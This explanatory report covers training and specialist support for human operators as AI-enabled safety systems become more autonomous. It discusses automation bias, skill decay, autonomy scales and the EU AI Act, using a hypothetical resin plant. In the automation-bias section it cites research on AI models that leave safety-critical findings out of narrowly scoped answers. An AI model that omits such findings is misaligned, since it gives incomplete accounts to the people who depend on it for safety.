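# Training and expert support for operators as AI-enabled safety systems become more autonomous

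## What an AI-enabled safety system asks of its operators

An AI-enabled safety system uses artificial intelligence to prevent or limit harm, either by itself or by helping people do so. Examples include a camera that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person nearby, and software that warns a control room when a chemical reaction is running too hot. The operators are the people who run or supervise the system during use, and the organisation is the company that deploys it. The system's level of autonomy is how much it senses, decides and does without a person, for a specified task under specified conditions.

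When an organisation makes an AI-enabled safety system more autonomous, its operators do less of the routine work. They still monitor the system and intervene when necessary, but interventions become rare and tend to be hard. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British-based professional body for engineers, advised organisations to consider whether operators then need more training, or support from specialists in AI or functional safety, but it gave no method for deciding.

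### Functional safety, and where AI enters it

A hypothetical plant makes resin for paint. Operators feed a reactive liquid into a stirred vessel, the ingredients react, and a jacket of cooling water carries away the heat. If the liquid goes in faster than the jacket can cool it, the mixture heats up, reacts faster still and may burst out of the vessel. So the plant has a temperature sensor, a simple controller and a valve. When the temperature passes a fixed limit, the controller shuts the feed valve and turns the cooling to full. This arrangement performs a safety function. Functional safety is the part of the plant's safety that depends on such functions working correctly when needed. The vessel's thick steel wall also protects people, but it isn't part of functional safety because nothing has to switch on for it to work.

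The formal definitions come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats them. A safety function serves to "achieve or maintain a safe state" for one specific hazardous event. A safe state is a condition in which people can leave the equipment without danger, which here means the feed is shut and the mixture is cool. The definition also covers non-technical measures, so an operator who answers an alarm can be part of functional safety. Still, IEC 61508 ranks relying on a well-informed operator last among the ways of reducing risk. Engineers should first design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for the people who use the equipment.

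AI can enter the resin plant in three places, and each asks something different of the operators.

AI can be part of the safety function itself. For example, a model might use a dozen sensors to estimate how close a reactor is to a runaway reaction, and shut the feed valve based on that estimate. If the model is wrong, the protection may fail, and an operator may be the only one left to notice.

AI can control the equipment while a conventional safety function protects the plant. The model sets feed and cooling to get the best resin, and the old fixed-limit controller still shuts the valve if the temperature rises too far. A bad model makes the conventional protection act more often. Under the classification in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, this AI has an indirect effect on safety because it changes how often that protection has to act.

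Or it can advise. The model warns that the temperature curve looks abnormal and recommends cutting the feed, and the operator decides. Everything then hangs on whether the operator can tell good advice from bad. (The international report also covers AI that engineers use to design safety functions, but that is a matter for engineers more than operators.)

### Scales of autonomy

Several industries have scales of autonomy. The one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the most useful for questions of training because it sorts systems by how much authority the human user keeps. It has four levels, from 0 to 3 (EASA, 2026). The sublevels below follow EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

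- Level 0: the AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: the person makes every decision. At 1A the AI improves the information, for example by sorting it or adding a prediction. At 1B it supports the choice itself, as when it suggests a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or corrects it.
- Level 2: the system can select and carry out actions, while the person oversees them and can override any of them. At 2A the person keeps full authority. The system may continue an automatic landing, say, but the pilot can still break it off. At 2B the person's authority becomes partial. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that makes some decisions in relative independence and shares out tasks with the pilot as the flight goes on.
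- Level 3: the system has the authority to make decisions and carry them out. At 3A a person can override it when an alert shows that safety requires it, like an operator who watches a fleet of drones and ends the flight of one. At 3B no person takes part.

The operator's role changes most between levels 2B and 3A. Up to 2B, the operator has to follow the work closely enough to intervene in any action. At 3A, the operator may know nothing about the situation until the system sends an alert. The guidance for level 3 is also the least settled. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that covers level 3 for the first time, including operations where the user is remote or absent. The draft was open for comment until 12 August.

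Road vehicles and railways have their own automation scales. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems* (Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues) summarises the six driving levels of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and the four grades of automation (GoA) for metros. The table aligns the scales by what the person still has to do. The match is rough, particularly in the last column, because nobody designed the scales to fit one another.

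| What remains for the person | Road (SAE) | Rail | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives; the system at most warns or protects | 0 | GoA1 | 1A, 1B |
| Drives with help, or watches and steps in | 1, 2 | GoA2 | 2A, 2B |
| Stands ready to take over | 3 | none | 3A |
| No driving, within set limits | 4 | GoA3 (staff on board), GoA4 (no staff on board) | 3A, 3B |
| No driving anywhere | 5 | none | 3B |

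Summaries disagree about SAE level 3. Hoem and colleagues say a person monitors all the time at that level. The nearest step in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, "conditional automation", requires only someone who is ready to take over. The table follows this second description because it is closer to SAE's own definition. The difference matters for training because a person on standby, unlike one who has been monitoring, has to work out what is happening under time pressure when trouble starts.

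### Why one number misleads

An organisation cannot work out its training needs from such a scale, partly because a high grade gives little indication of how many people the system needs or where they should be. Singapore introduced driverless metro trains in 2003 and monitored them from a control centre, but by 2018 most of them had staff on board again, according to Hoem and colleagues. When a train broke down, a driver on board could assess the fault at once, while a driver elsewhere first had to travel to it. St. Olav Hospital in Norway has 21 automated carts that follow fixed paths at about 2 km/h. Even this simple job involves 100 to 130 minor incidents a year, and the hospital keeps an operator in the control centre at all times to deal with conflicts and blocked routes.

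The level can also change from one hour to the next. A ship may steer itself in open water and come under close human control in the traffic outside a harbour. SAE allows for this by attaching its level to whichever driving feature is engaged. EASA instead gives the whole system a fixed level, the highest that any of its functions reaches. A fixed level suits a regulator who has to decide how much evidence to demand, but it is less helpful to an operator, who has to cope with whatever the system is doing at the time.

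The deeper trouble is that a single number lumps together different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the observation that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their model, on which EASA built its own levels, divides a task into four functions:

1. acquiring information, which means sensing and recording it;
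2. analysing it, which means working out what it implies, including what is likely to happen next;
3. choosing among the possible actions;
4. carrying out the chosen action.

Designers can automate each of these to a low or a high degree, independently of the others.

Suppose the resin plant is choosing between two designs that would need different training courses. In the first, a model reads all the sensors and displays a single estimate of how many minutes remain before the reaction runs away, and the operators decide what to do and work the valves themselves. They stay practised with the valves but stop reading raw temperatures, so they will struggle when the estimate is wrong. In the second, the operators read the temperatures, judge the state of the batch and pick one of three responses, and an AI carries out the whole valve sequence. They stay practised at judging the batch but not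 at working the valves, so they will struggle when the sequence stops halfway and somebody has to finish it by hand.

On EASA's scale, the first design would probably count as 1A and the second as 2A, because the AI acts in the second. Yet the first arguably takes away more of the operators' understanding of the process, and so calls for more training. An organisation that set its training budget by level would spend more on the second.

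### Operators and two kinds of specialist

Operators know the equipment and how it is behaving today, including which pump is noisy, what the last shift changed and how a normal batch looks and sounds, but they do not usually know how a model produced its output.

Expert support is help from an AI specialist or a functional safety specialist, whether on shift, on call or through regular review. The AI specialist understands how the developers built the model, where it is valid and how it fails. The functional safety specialist understands the hazards, the safety functions and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

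Replacing a temperature sensor at the resin plant shows how little these kinds of knowledge overlap. Maintenance staff install a newer type that reads slightly differently. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives a nearly identical case, a new sensor with a different bias voltage, as an example of data drift, in which incoming data no longer resemble the model's training data and the model's performance falls. The operators may notice first, because the batch looks thicker than the model's estimate would suggest, but they cannot tell from that whether the model is still usable. The AI specialist can recognise and measure the drift but may not realise that an error of five degrees is harmless early in the batch and dangerous at the end. The functional safety specialist knows which protections depend on the estimate, and whether the case for running the plant still holds with an error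 of that size, but has to ask someone else how large the error could become.

The IET warns that people in safety engineering and people in AI have so far rarely experienced each other's field, so organisations may struggle to find one specialist who can cover both. It also distinguishes two duties that are easily confused. A responsible person must ensure that the organisation uses the system only within its operating domain, meaning the environments where it is known to work. The operator must understand which situations to be alert to in order to correct anomalous behaviour before it affects safety. This is hard to do if nobody has told them where the operating domain ends.

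### The IET's advice and the reasoning behind it

The IET's guidance gives its advice on training and support in one sentence, item (d) in the list of human-factors considerations in section 9.8. The IET does not specify the level of autonomy at which the need begins or who should receive the training, though its reasoning earlier in the chapter, in section 9.2, suggests operators.

The IET reasons that operators of a largely autonomous system get little practical experience of its various modes of operation, so they will need training for abnormal and exceptional conditions unless the system can reach a safe state automatically. It also expects less supervision to shift human-factors problems rather than reduce their number, with some moving back into development, where mistaken assumptions about people become part of the model before any operator uses it.

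The remaining interventions are hard because they are stressful and mentally demanding, they occur in conditions that people rarely experience, and the person needs time to understand what is happening (Section 9.4). AI can make them harder, since highly autonomous systems tend to have fewer displays and indicators, and an approaching hazardous state may be difficult to predict or to explain to a supervisor. The IET gives designers the first responsibility. They should write warnings that require as little understanding of the AI as possible, and set the bounds for handing over control so that, for any foreseen failure, some human response can reach a safe state in time. Unforeseen failures may have neither a rehearsed response nor a well-worded warning, which is probably the strongest reason to have a specialist available.

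The exception for an automatic safe state takes up only a single clause, but it can remove much of the need for training, or appear to. Suppose the resin plant's model starts to produce nonsense while the cooling works. The conventional controller shuts the feed, the jacket cools the batch, and the operators need no special skill to stay safe. If the cooling water has failed, however, shutting the feed leaves a hot batch that goes on reacting, and someone has to decide quickly whether to add a chemical that stops the reaction but ruins the resin. The operators need far more skill in the second case, although the plant and its level of autonomy are the same. Even when the safe state works, somebody must find out what went wrong and judge when it is safe to start again.

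Human oversight does not necessarily make up for the lack of an automatic safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add risks of its own. Its example is a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over. EASA likewise says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role must be clear and workable, with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

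The worry about lost practice is much older than current AI. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set it out in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate. This may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to supporting the person who has to do them. The remaining tasks are generally of two kinds. The operator monitors the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either calls a more experienced operator or takes over. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of how strongly to adjust a control and when. Monitoring also requires skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking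 at. The operator's contribution therefore becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Bainbridge's best-known line, quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), is that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts.

This argument is about what ought to happen, and experiments on operators are needed to show how far it does. One of its assumptions is also dated. Bainbridge had in mind plants where people had once done by hand everything the machines later took over, but *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on the paper, points out that many of today's systems were automatic from the start. If the resin plant opened last year with its AI already in place, its operators have no old skill to keep up. The organisation has to build the skill from nothing, without a period of manual running. Such a plant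 may also lack the "more experienced operator" whom Bainbridge's operator could call, and if the fault lies in the model, long experience of making resin might not be the right experience.

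## What happens to operators when automation does more

Suppose the cooling water fails at the resin plant while the AI's estimate is wrong, and the operator on shift fails to save the batch. The operator may have been busy elsewhere and not known how hot the vessel was. Or they may have seen the temperature climb but trusted the AI, which showed a normal reaction. Or they may have understood the problem at once but forgotten how to add the stopping chemical, because they had last done it two years earlier.

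An accident report might call all of these operator error, but they need different remedies. Practice with the stopping chemical would not have helped the operator who trusted the AI, and a clearer display would not have helped the one who had forgotten the procedure. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes the same problems in people who check work with an automated aid: losing track of events, trusting the aid too readily, and no longer being good enough at the task. A person can lose track of a process within minutes, but a well-learned skill usually takes much longer to fade, so a simulator session can reveal much about attention and trust but very little about the loss of skill.

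### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators are "out of the loop" when they lack it because a machine has been doing the work.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of AI that applied rules written by people. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively following it. Someone who only approves a route can skip looking up the facts needed to choose one, usually without any harm.

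The participants were students doing a single task, so the experiment is better evidence of how people lose awareness than of how badly an experienced crew would cope.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes how operators can be slower or less accurate after automation fails than when they do the same task without automated support. An operator at the resin plant who takes over after three uneventful hours of automated operation may therefore do worse than if they had run the whole batch by hand, even if they have lost none of their skills.

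Drivers who used automated driving also overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond, according to research by the psychologists George Nasser and Ben Morrison at Macquarie University in Australia, reported in Downes (2025), *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*. These drivers recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving themselves.

Training can teach operators what to check first when they take over, but it cannot give them current readings such as the temperature of today's batch, so any remedy for lost awareness has to work during the shift. The organisation can provide a display that helps operators quickly catch up on the state of the process, set alerts early enough to leave time for that, or leave operators some of the work so that they have a reason to keep monitoring.

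### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss problems it does not flag. It can affect even operators who are watching the process. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010. According to Gan and Gan's summary of that review, people who use an imperfect aid, including experts, make both kinds of mistake, and neither training nor instructions had prevented them. This is a concern for any organisation that plans to deal with automation bias by adding a warning to the induction course.

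The reason seems to be that people pay less attention to whatever the automation is already handling, a finding that *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites from the same review. This habit is usually sensible. If the resin plant's estimate has been right for 500 batches, an operator who checked the raw temperatures every time found no errors and had less time for other work. But with a more reliable model, the first bad batch comes later, when the operator is probably less prepared for it.

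The paper studies AI models that omit safety-critical findings when given a narrow task, although they would otherwise report them. For example, a radiologist might ask a model about a broken rib and get no mention of a shadow on the lung. The paper cites a 2012 review in which clinicians deferred to automated advice even when it was wrong, and predicts from this that a clinician would not independently find what the model had left out. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from work on much older systems and did not measure it in clinicians.

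Experiments with AI advice point the same way. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people often accepted wrong suggestions from an AI, according to Gan and Gan. The AI models of that time are now outdated, though people have presumably changed less. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which participants watched simulated air traffic for aircraft that might come into conflict. They had a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a second aid that did more of the task. When the second aid failed, a reliable highlighter could help them notice. When the highlighter failed too, they were worse at detecting the second aid's failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighter to show them where to look.

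The resin plant could easily have the same problem if it keeps an old temperature alarm as a check on the AI's estimate. If the alarm has its own sensor, it may well alert an operator who trusts the model too much. But if the alarm and the AI share a sensor and that sensor drifts, both will falsely reassure the operator.

Nobody yet knows how well these findings carry over to generative AI, such as an assistant that answers operators' questions in ordinary language. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in bounded domains, and that the effects might persist, intensify or change under other conditions. Even that training was often limited, since many participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment.

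The remedy for operators' deference to the model is to give them evidence that does not come from it, a reason to check that evidence, and enough time to do so. Knowing more about resin chemistry may help operators interpret the evidence, but only if they check it.

### Losing the skill

Skill decay is the loss of ability through lack of practice. To detect it, an organisation has to measure how well operators do a task when the AI is absent or wrong, because their results with the AI on can stay excellent even as they lose the skill.

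The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres introduced it to help with detection. Gan and Gan report that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

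Deference cannot easily explain the drop, because the doctors had no AI to defer to in these examinations. They had not been out of the loop either, since they did the examination themselves from the start. Lost skill is a natural explanation, but the study was observational, and Gan and Gan warn that it does not separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. The doctors might have searched less hard on days without the AI, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas. The drop is large enough that an organisation should check for a similar decline among its own operators, but it should not expect one of the same size.

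Aviation has a longer record. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manually flown precision approach. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had also found a link between recent flying and manual handling in simulator tests. These studies are observational too, and pilots who seek out manual flying may be better at it to begin with. Still, the random selection and size of the 2016 sample make its result hard to dismiss, and that result undermines the common staffing assumption that the most experienced operators are the readiest to take over. An operator with twenty years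 at the resin plant who has spent the last five watching the AI may be less ready to run a batch by hand than a colleague with three years' experience who did it last month.

Some parts of a skill fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. This fits a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) add that retention in safety-critical professions depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and task complexity.

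These findings refine Bainbridge's worry about manual skill. They suggest that operators may keep the physical movements but lose the thinking that should guide them. At the resin plant, operators would still be able to work the feed valve long after they had become slow to judge from raw temperatures whether to close it. A refresher course that only had them turn valves would practise the skill they are least likely to lose.

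A new plant faces a different problem, because its operators may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave people AI assistance while they learned a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. The assistance affected how much they learned, and the outcome varied with how they used it. Gan and Gan count this as evidence about how skills form rather than how they decay, which makes it more relevant to the resin plant that opened with its AI already running. If newcomers learn the process by asking the AI what to do, the organisation cannot assume that months on shift will teach them to manage without it.

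Nobody has yet followed operators from a change in practice to a change in later unaided detection, and then to the time retraining takes. Gan and Gan, who write mainly about how much skill an organisation should hold in reserve, say that no existing evidence isolates that link.

### Does the harm grow with the degree of automation?

Researchers have argued for years about whether these problems grow steadily worse as automation increases. If they did, an organisation could set its training budget by the level of autonomy.

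The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation brings better performance while it works and worse performance when it fails. The name comes from the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), base this claim on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had published with another colleague in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of any one function, or when it moves on from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

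For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs from least to most automated. They ranked the results too, counting two results as different only if the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every step goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern. They averaged these correlations across experiments.

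| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

All the figures were statistically significant except the one for workload, which just missed the usual threshold. On average, then, there was a trade-off, but the benefit was more consistent than the harm. Only five of the nine experiments with data on failure found that people did worse as automation increased. The method also discards the size of each effect, so these figures don't show how late the participants recovered.

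The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared aids that only inform with aids that also help to choose the action, with a correlation of +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers concluded that people are most vulnerable once a machine takes over some of the choosing, and recommended keeping operators involved in decisions wherever manual recovery matters. The advice is sensible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found about passive processing. But only two of the six experiments appear to have supplied data on failure, which is little evidence for so strong a correlation.

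The resin plant also cannot use the meta-analysis to choose between an AI that analyses the sensors and one that works the valves. The researchers said they could not rank a design that automates an early function heavily against one that automates a later function lightly, and none of their 18 experiments compared the two. Both resin designs leave the choice of response to the operators. If the plant considered a third design, in which the AI also chose the response, the warning about automating that choice would apply.

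### The nuclear control room

The main objection to the lumberjack effect is that most of the experiments behind it tested only students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), observed that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Across these four, the pattern largely disappeared. More automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse routine performance in one of the military studies, and no significant difference in the other two. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the predictions might hold for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence for them in complex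 work.

Four studies cannot prove much either way. One had only six participants, and a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a sample that small.

Jamieson and Skraaning therefore drew on their own experiment, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and the plant's behaviour. Each crew used four versions of a computerised procedure system, ranging from manual to highly automated. The system guided them through a test of the pressure-relief valves, during which one valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance followed by an automatic reactor shutdown made the faulty valve a problem again, and the crew had to close a second valve to avoid losing coolant.

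Contrary to the lumberjack account, Jamieson and Skraaning did not find that the crews with the most automation coped worst, either in handling the failure or in workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in their measure of it.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and gave five reasons. One was that an experiment with only eight crews might have missed a real effect. Another was that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. A third was that the crews reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased, reports that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

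The other two objections are more serious. One concerns how awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The other objection is that the valve had failed but the procedure system was still working. A working procedure system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so better results with more automation would not be surprising.

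Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To answer the point about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis considerably more power to detect an effect. They still found no significant influence of automation on response time or task performance. They have since explained that the stuck valve did disrupt the automation, because the procedure system could not move to its next step until the plant met certain conditions. Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argues that researchers have often defined failure too narrowly or too broadly to test their own predictions, and reviews aviation events that a narrow definition would leave out. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for instance, the automation acted on false information from a sensor, and it made little difference to the pilots whether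 the fault lay in the automation or the sensor.

The extra data largely resolve the objection about sample size. The objection about awareness still stands, because a rating of importance is a poor substitute for knowing the state of the plant. Both sides are partly right about the valve. A stuck valve that halts a procedure is a realistic failure, and the crews coped with it. But a crew can see when a procedure system has stopped, whereas the resin plant's model might keep displaying a plausible number after a sensor has drifted, with no sign that anything is wrong. The nuclear experiment did not test that second kind of failure, for which automation bias matters most.

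Real failures are rarer than those in either body of evidence. People often miss an aid's first failure and catch later ones more reliably, but most experiments present several failures in a single session. Each nuclear crew faced a stuck valve in every scenario, although crews still varied a good deal in whether they found the solution. A resin operator might work for two years before facing the first serious failure.

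### What an organisation can infer

Which evidence is the better guide to an organisation's training needs depends on who its operators are and how its system is likely to fail, so the level of autonomy alone is not enough to determine those needs. The resin plant's operators know their work far better than students who have practised for an afternoon, but they are unlikely to have had the preparation of a licensed nuclear crew. If the main concern at the plant is a stuck valve while the AI works properly and shows what it is doing, the nuclear results give some reason to expect that more automation will do no harm, and it may even help. The laboratory results and the research on automation bias are the safer guide if the main concern is a model that is wrong without any visible sign.

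The nuclear results do not justify cutting training. The people who coped so well were licensed operators, and their training may be why they coped.

The experiments on both sides of the dispute also reveal little about skill decay, because they compared designs over hours or days, too short a time for anyone to lose a skill. A crew that handles failures well in its first month with a new system may handle them badly in its third year. Operators' self-ratings will not settle the matter, because they can err in either direction. The Macquarie drivers overestimated their readiness, while the nuclear crews felt further out of the loop than their performance suggested.

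Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall in unaided performance only because they had figures from before the AI was in use. The resin plant will need its own baseline figures, which are easiest to collect before it raises the level of autonomy, while operators still do the work by hand.

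## What law and standards require, and what they leave open

Neither EU law nor the main functional safety standard requires the resin plant to collect such baseline figures. Both require competent people, but in terms so general that a plant could comply in very different ways. They specify who is responsible for competence much more firmly than how much competence is enough.

### AI literacy

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has included a duty on staff knowledge since February 2025. The duty applies to providers, which develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and to deployers, such as the resin plant, which use one in their work. The Act uses "operator" for all the companies in the supply chain, so its duties on "operators" do not fall on the people in the control room.

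Article 4 originally required these companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who runs or uses AI on their behalf. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that text from 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the old and new wording side by side and shows that much of the rest survives. Companies must still take into account people's knowledge, experience and training, and the context in which they will use the system.

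Lawmakers made the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. The change may make little practical difference to a hazardous plant, since the Act never defined "sufficient". But safety managers have lost a useful argument for a training budget.

The larger limitation is the definition of AI literacy, which the amendment did not change. It covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, but not the ability to do the job without the AI. For example, a resin operator could learn a lot about how models fail and still have forgotten how to add the stopping chemical.

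### Oversight of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding but apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people who oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Awareness is a modest aim, given the evidence that instructions and training have not prevented the bias.

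Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If a resin operator is trained to tell that the model's estimate is wrong but lacks the authority to cut the feed without a manager's approval, the plant has met only part of the requirement. The word "support" is the closest the Act comes to addressing the IET's question about specialists. It could mean an AI specialist on call, a second operator or a good manual. The Act does not specify which, or how an organisation should decide what is "necessary".

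Article 9, on risk management, requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer when they choose measures to reduce risk. They must also offer training where appropriate. The provider should therefore already have made an assumption about how skilled its users are. The resin plant can ask for that assumption in writing and compare it with the skills of its own shift teams.

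### Which systems, and from when

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment.

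Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanation, if a provider lawfully sold one unit before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A plant could therefore install a new unit in 2029 without coming under Article 26. The exemption would probably end if the provider redesigned the system to make it more autonomous, but it might not if the plant switched on a more autonomous mode that was there from the start, even though the operators' work would change just as much.

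The amendment also redefined "safety component" as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. At the resin plant, a model that shuts the feed valve to prevent a runaway reaction clearly has such a purpose. A model that only warns of a runaway most likely does too, even though the operator makes the decision. A model that adjusts the feed to improve the resin is harder to classify. The Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider could argue that the fixed-limit controller prevents any danger, and an inspector could reply that a bad model makes the plant depend on that controller more often.

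### Machinery and aviation

The Digital Omnibus separated the duty on designers of machinery from the duty on its users. It moved the EU's machinery regulation to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems. Read literally, this excludes Articles 4, 14 and 26. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 14, and the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They need not reflect Article 26, so manufacturers will have to make oversight possible, but nothing in these provisions obliges users to assign competent people to it.

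This could produce odd results within a single plant. EU law on pressure equipment stays in Section A, where the AI Act applies directly. Article 26 will therefore apply to the resin plant's AI if it is a safety component of the vessel as pressure equipment and the vessel needs a third-party assessment. It will not apply to a similar AI that stops the robot arm used to stack the drums. The Commission can relax some duties for Section A products where other law protects people equally well, but not the duties in Article 26.

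General workplace law covers much of what the AI Act leaves open. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to train workers when they introduce new equipment or technology, to adapt the training to new or changed risks, and to repeat it periodically if necessary. This duty applies whether or not the AI is high-risk, and it doesn't depend on the AI Act's dates. For a plant that is about to make its system more autonomous, the directive is probably more useful than Article 4 of the AI Act.

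Aviation was already in Section B. The European Union has now amended seven articles of its main aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". This gives aviation rule-makers more freedom than machinery rule-makers, whose new rules must reflect those requirements.

### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 gives more guidance than the AI Act on what an organisation should weigh when deciding how competent someone needs to be. The 2010 edition requires an organisation to have procedures to ensure that everyone responsible for any stage of a safety system's life, including operation, has the training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications for their specific duties. The procedures must provide for refreshing and reassessing competence, and the organisation must document the results.

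The standard then lists factors to take into account. They include the person's responsibilities, how much supervision the person needs, and how closely their earlier experience matches the new duties and the technology. Others concern knowledge of engineering, of safety engineering and of the law. Three of the factors work as a sliding scale. The organisation must specify competence more rigorously:

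- the worse the consequences if the safety system fails;
- the higher its safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably a safety function must work;
- the newer or less tried the design or application.

The level of autonomy is not on the list, but the standard would probably still require greater competence if the resin plant let its model shut the feed valve instead of only recommending it. The application would be new, and more would depend on the model. The factor on experience would also matter, because even long-serving operators may know only the old technology.

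These factors suit engineers better than shift operators. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, is more specific about operators. It requires training on the hazard the safety system protects against, the limits at which the system acts, what it then does, when to use a bypass, how to shut down manually, and what to do about diagnostic alarms. This training works well for the resin plant's old controller, which acts at one fixed temperature, but less well for a model that combines a dozen sensors, since there may be no single limit for an operator to learn.

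ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, treats the level of automation as a factor to examine when assessing risk, because it affects how much operators can find out about the system's behaviour and how much they can intervene. But the report contains guidance rather than requirements, and it does not specify how much training operators need at each level.

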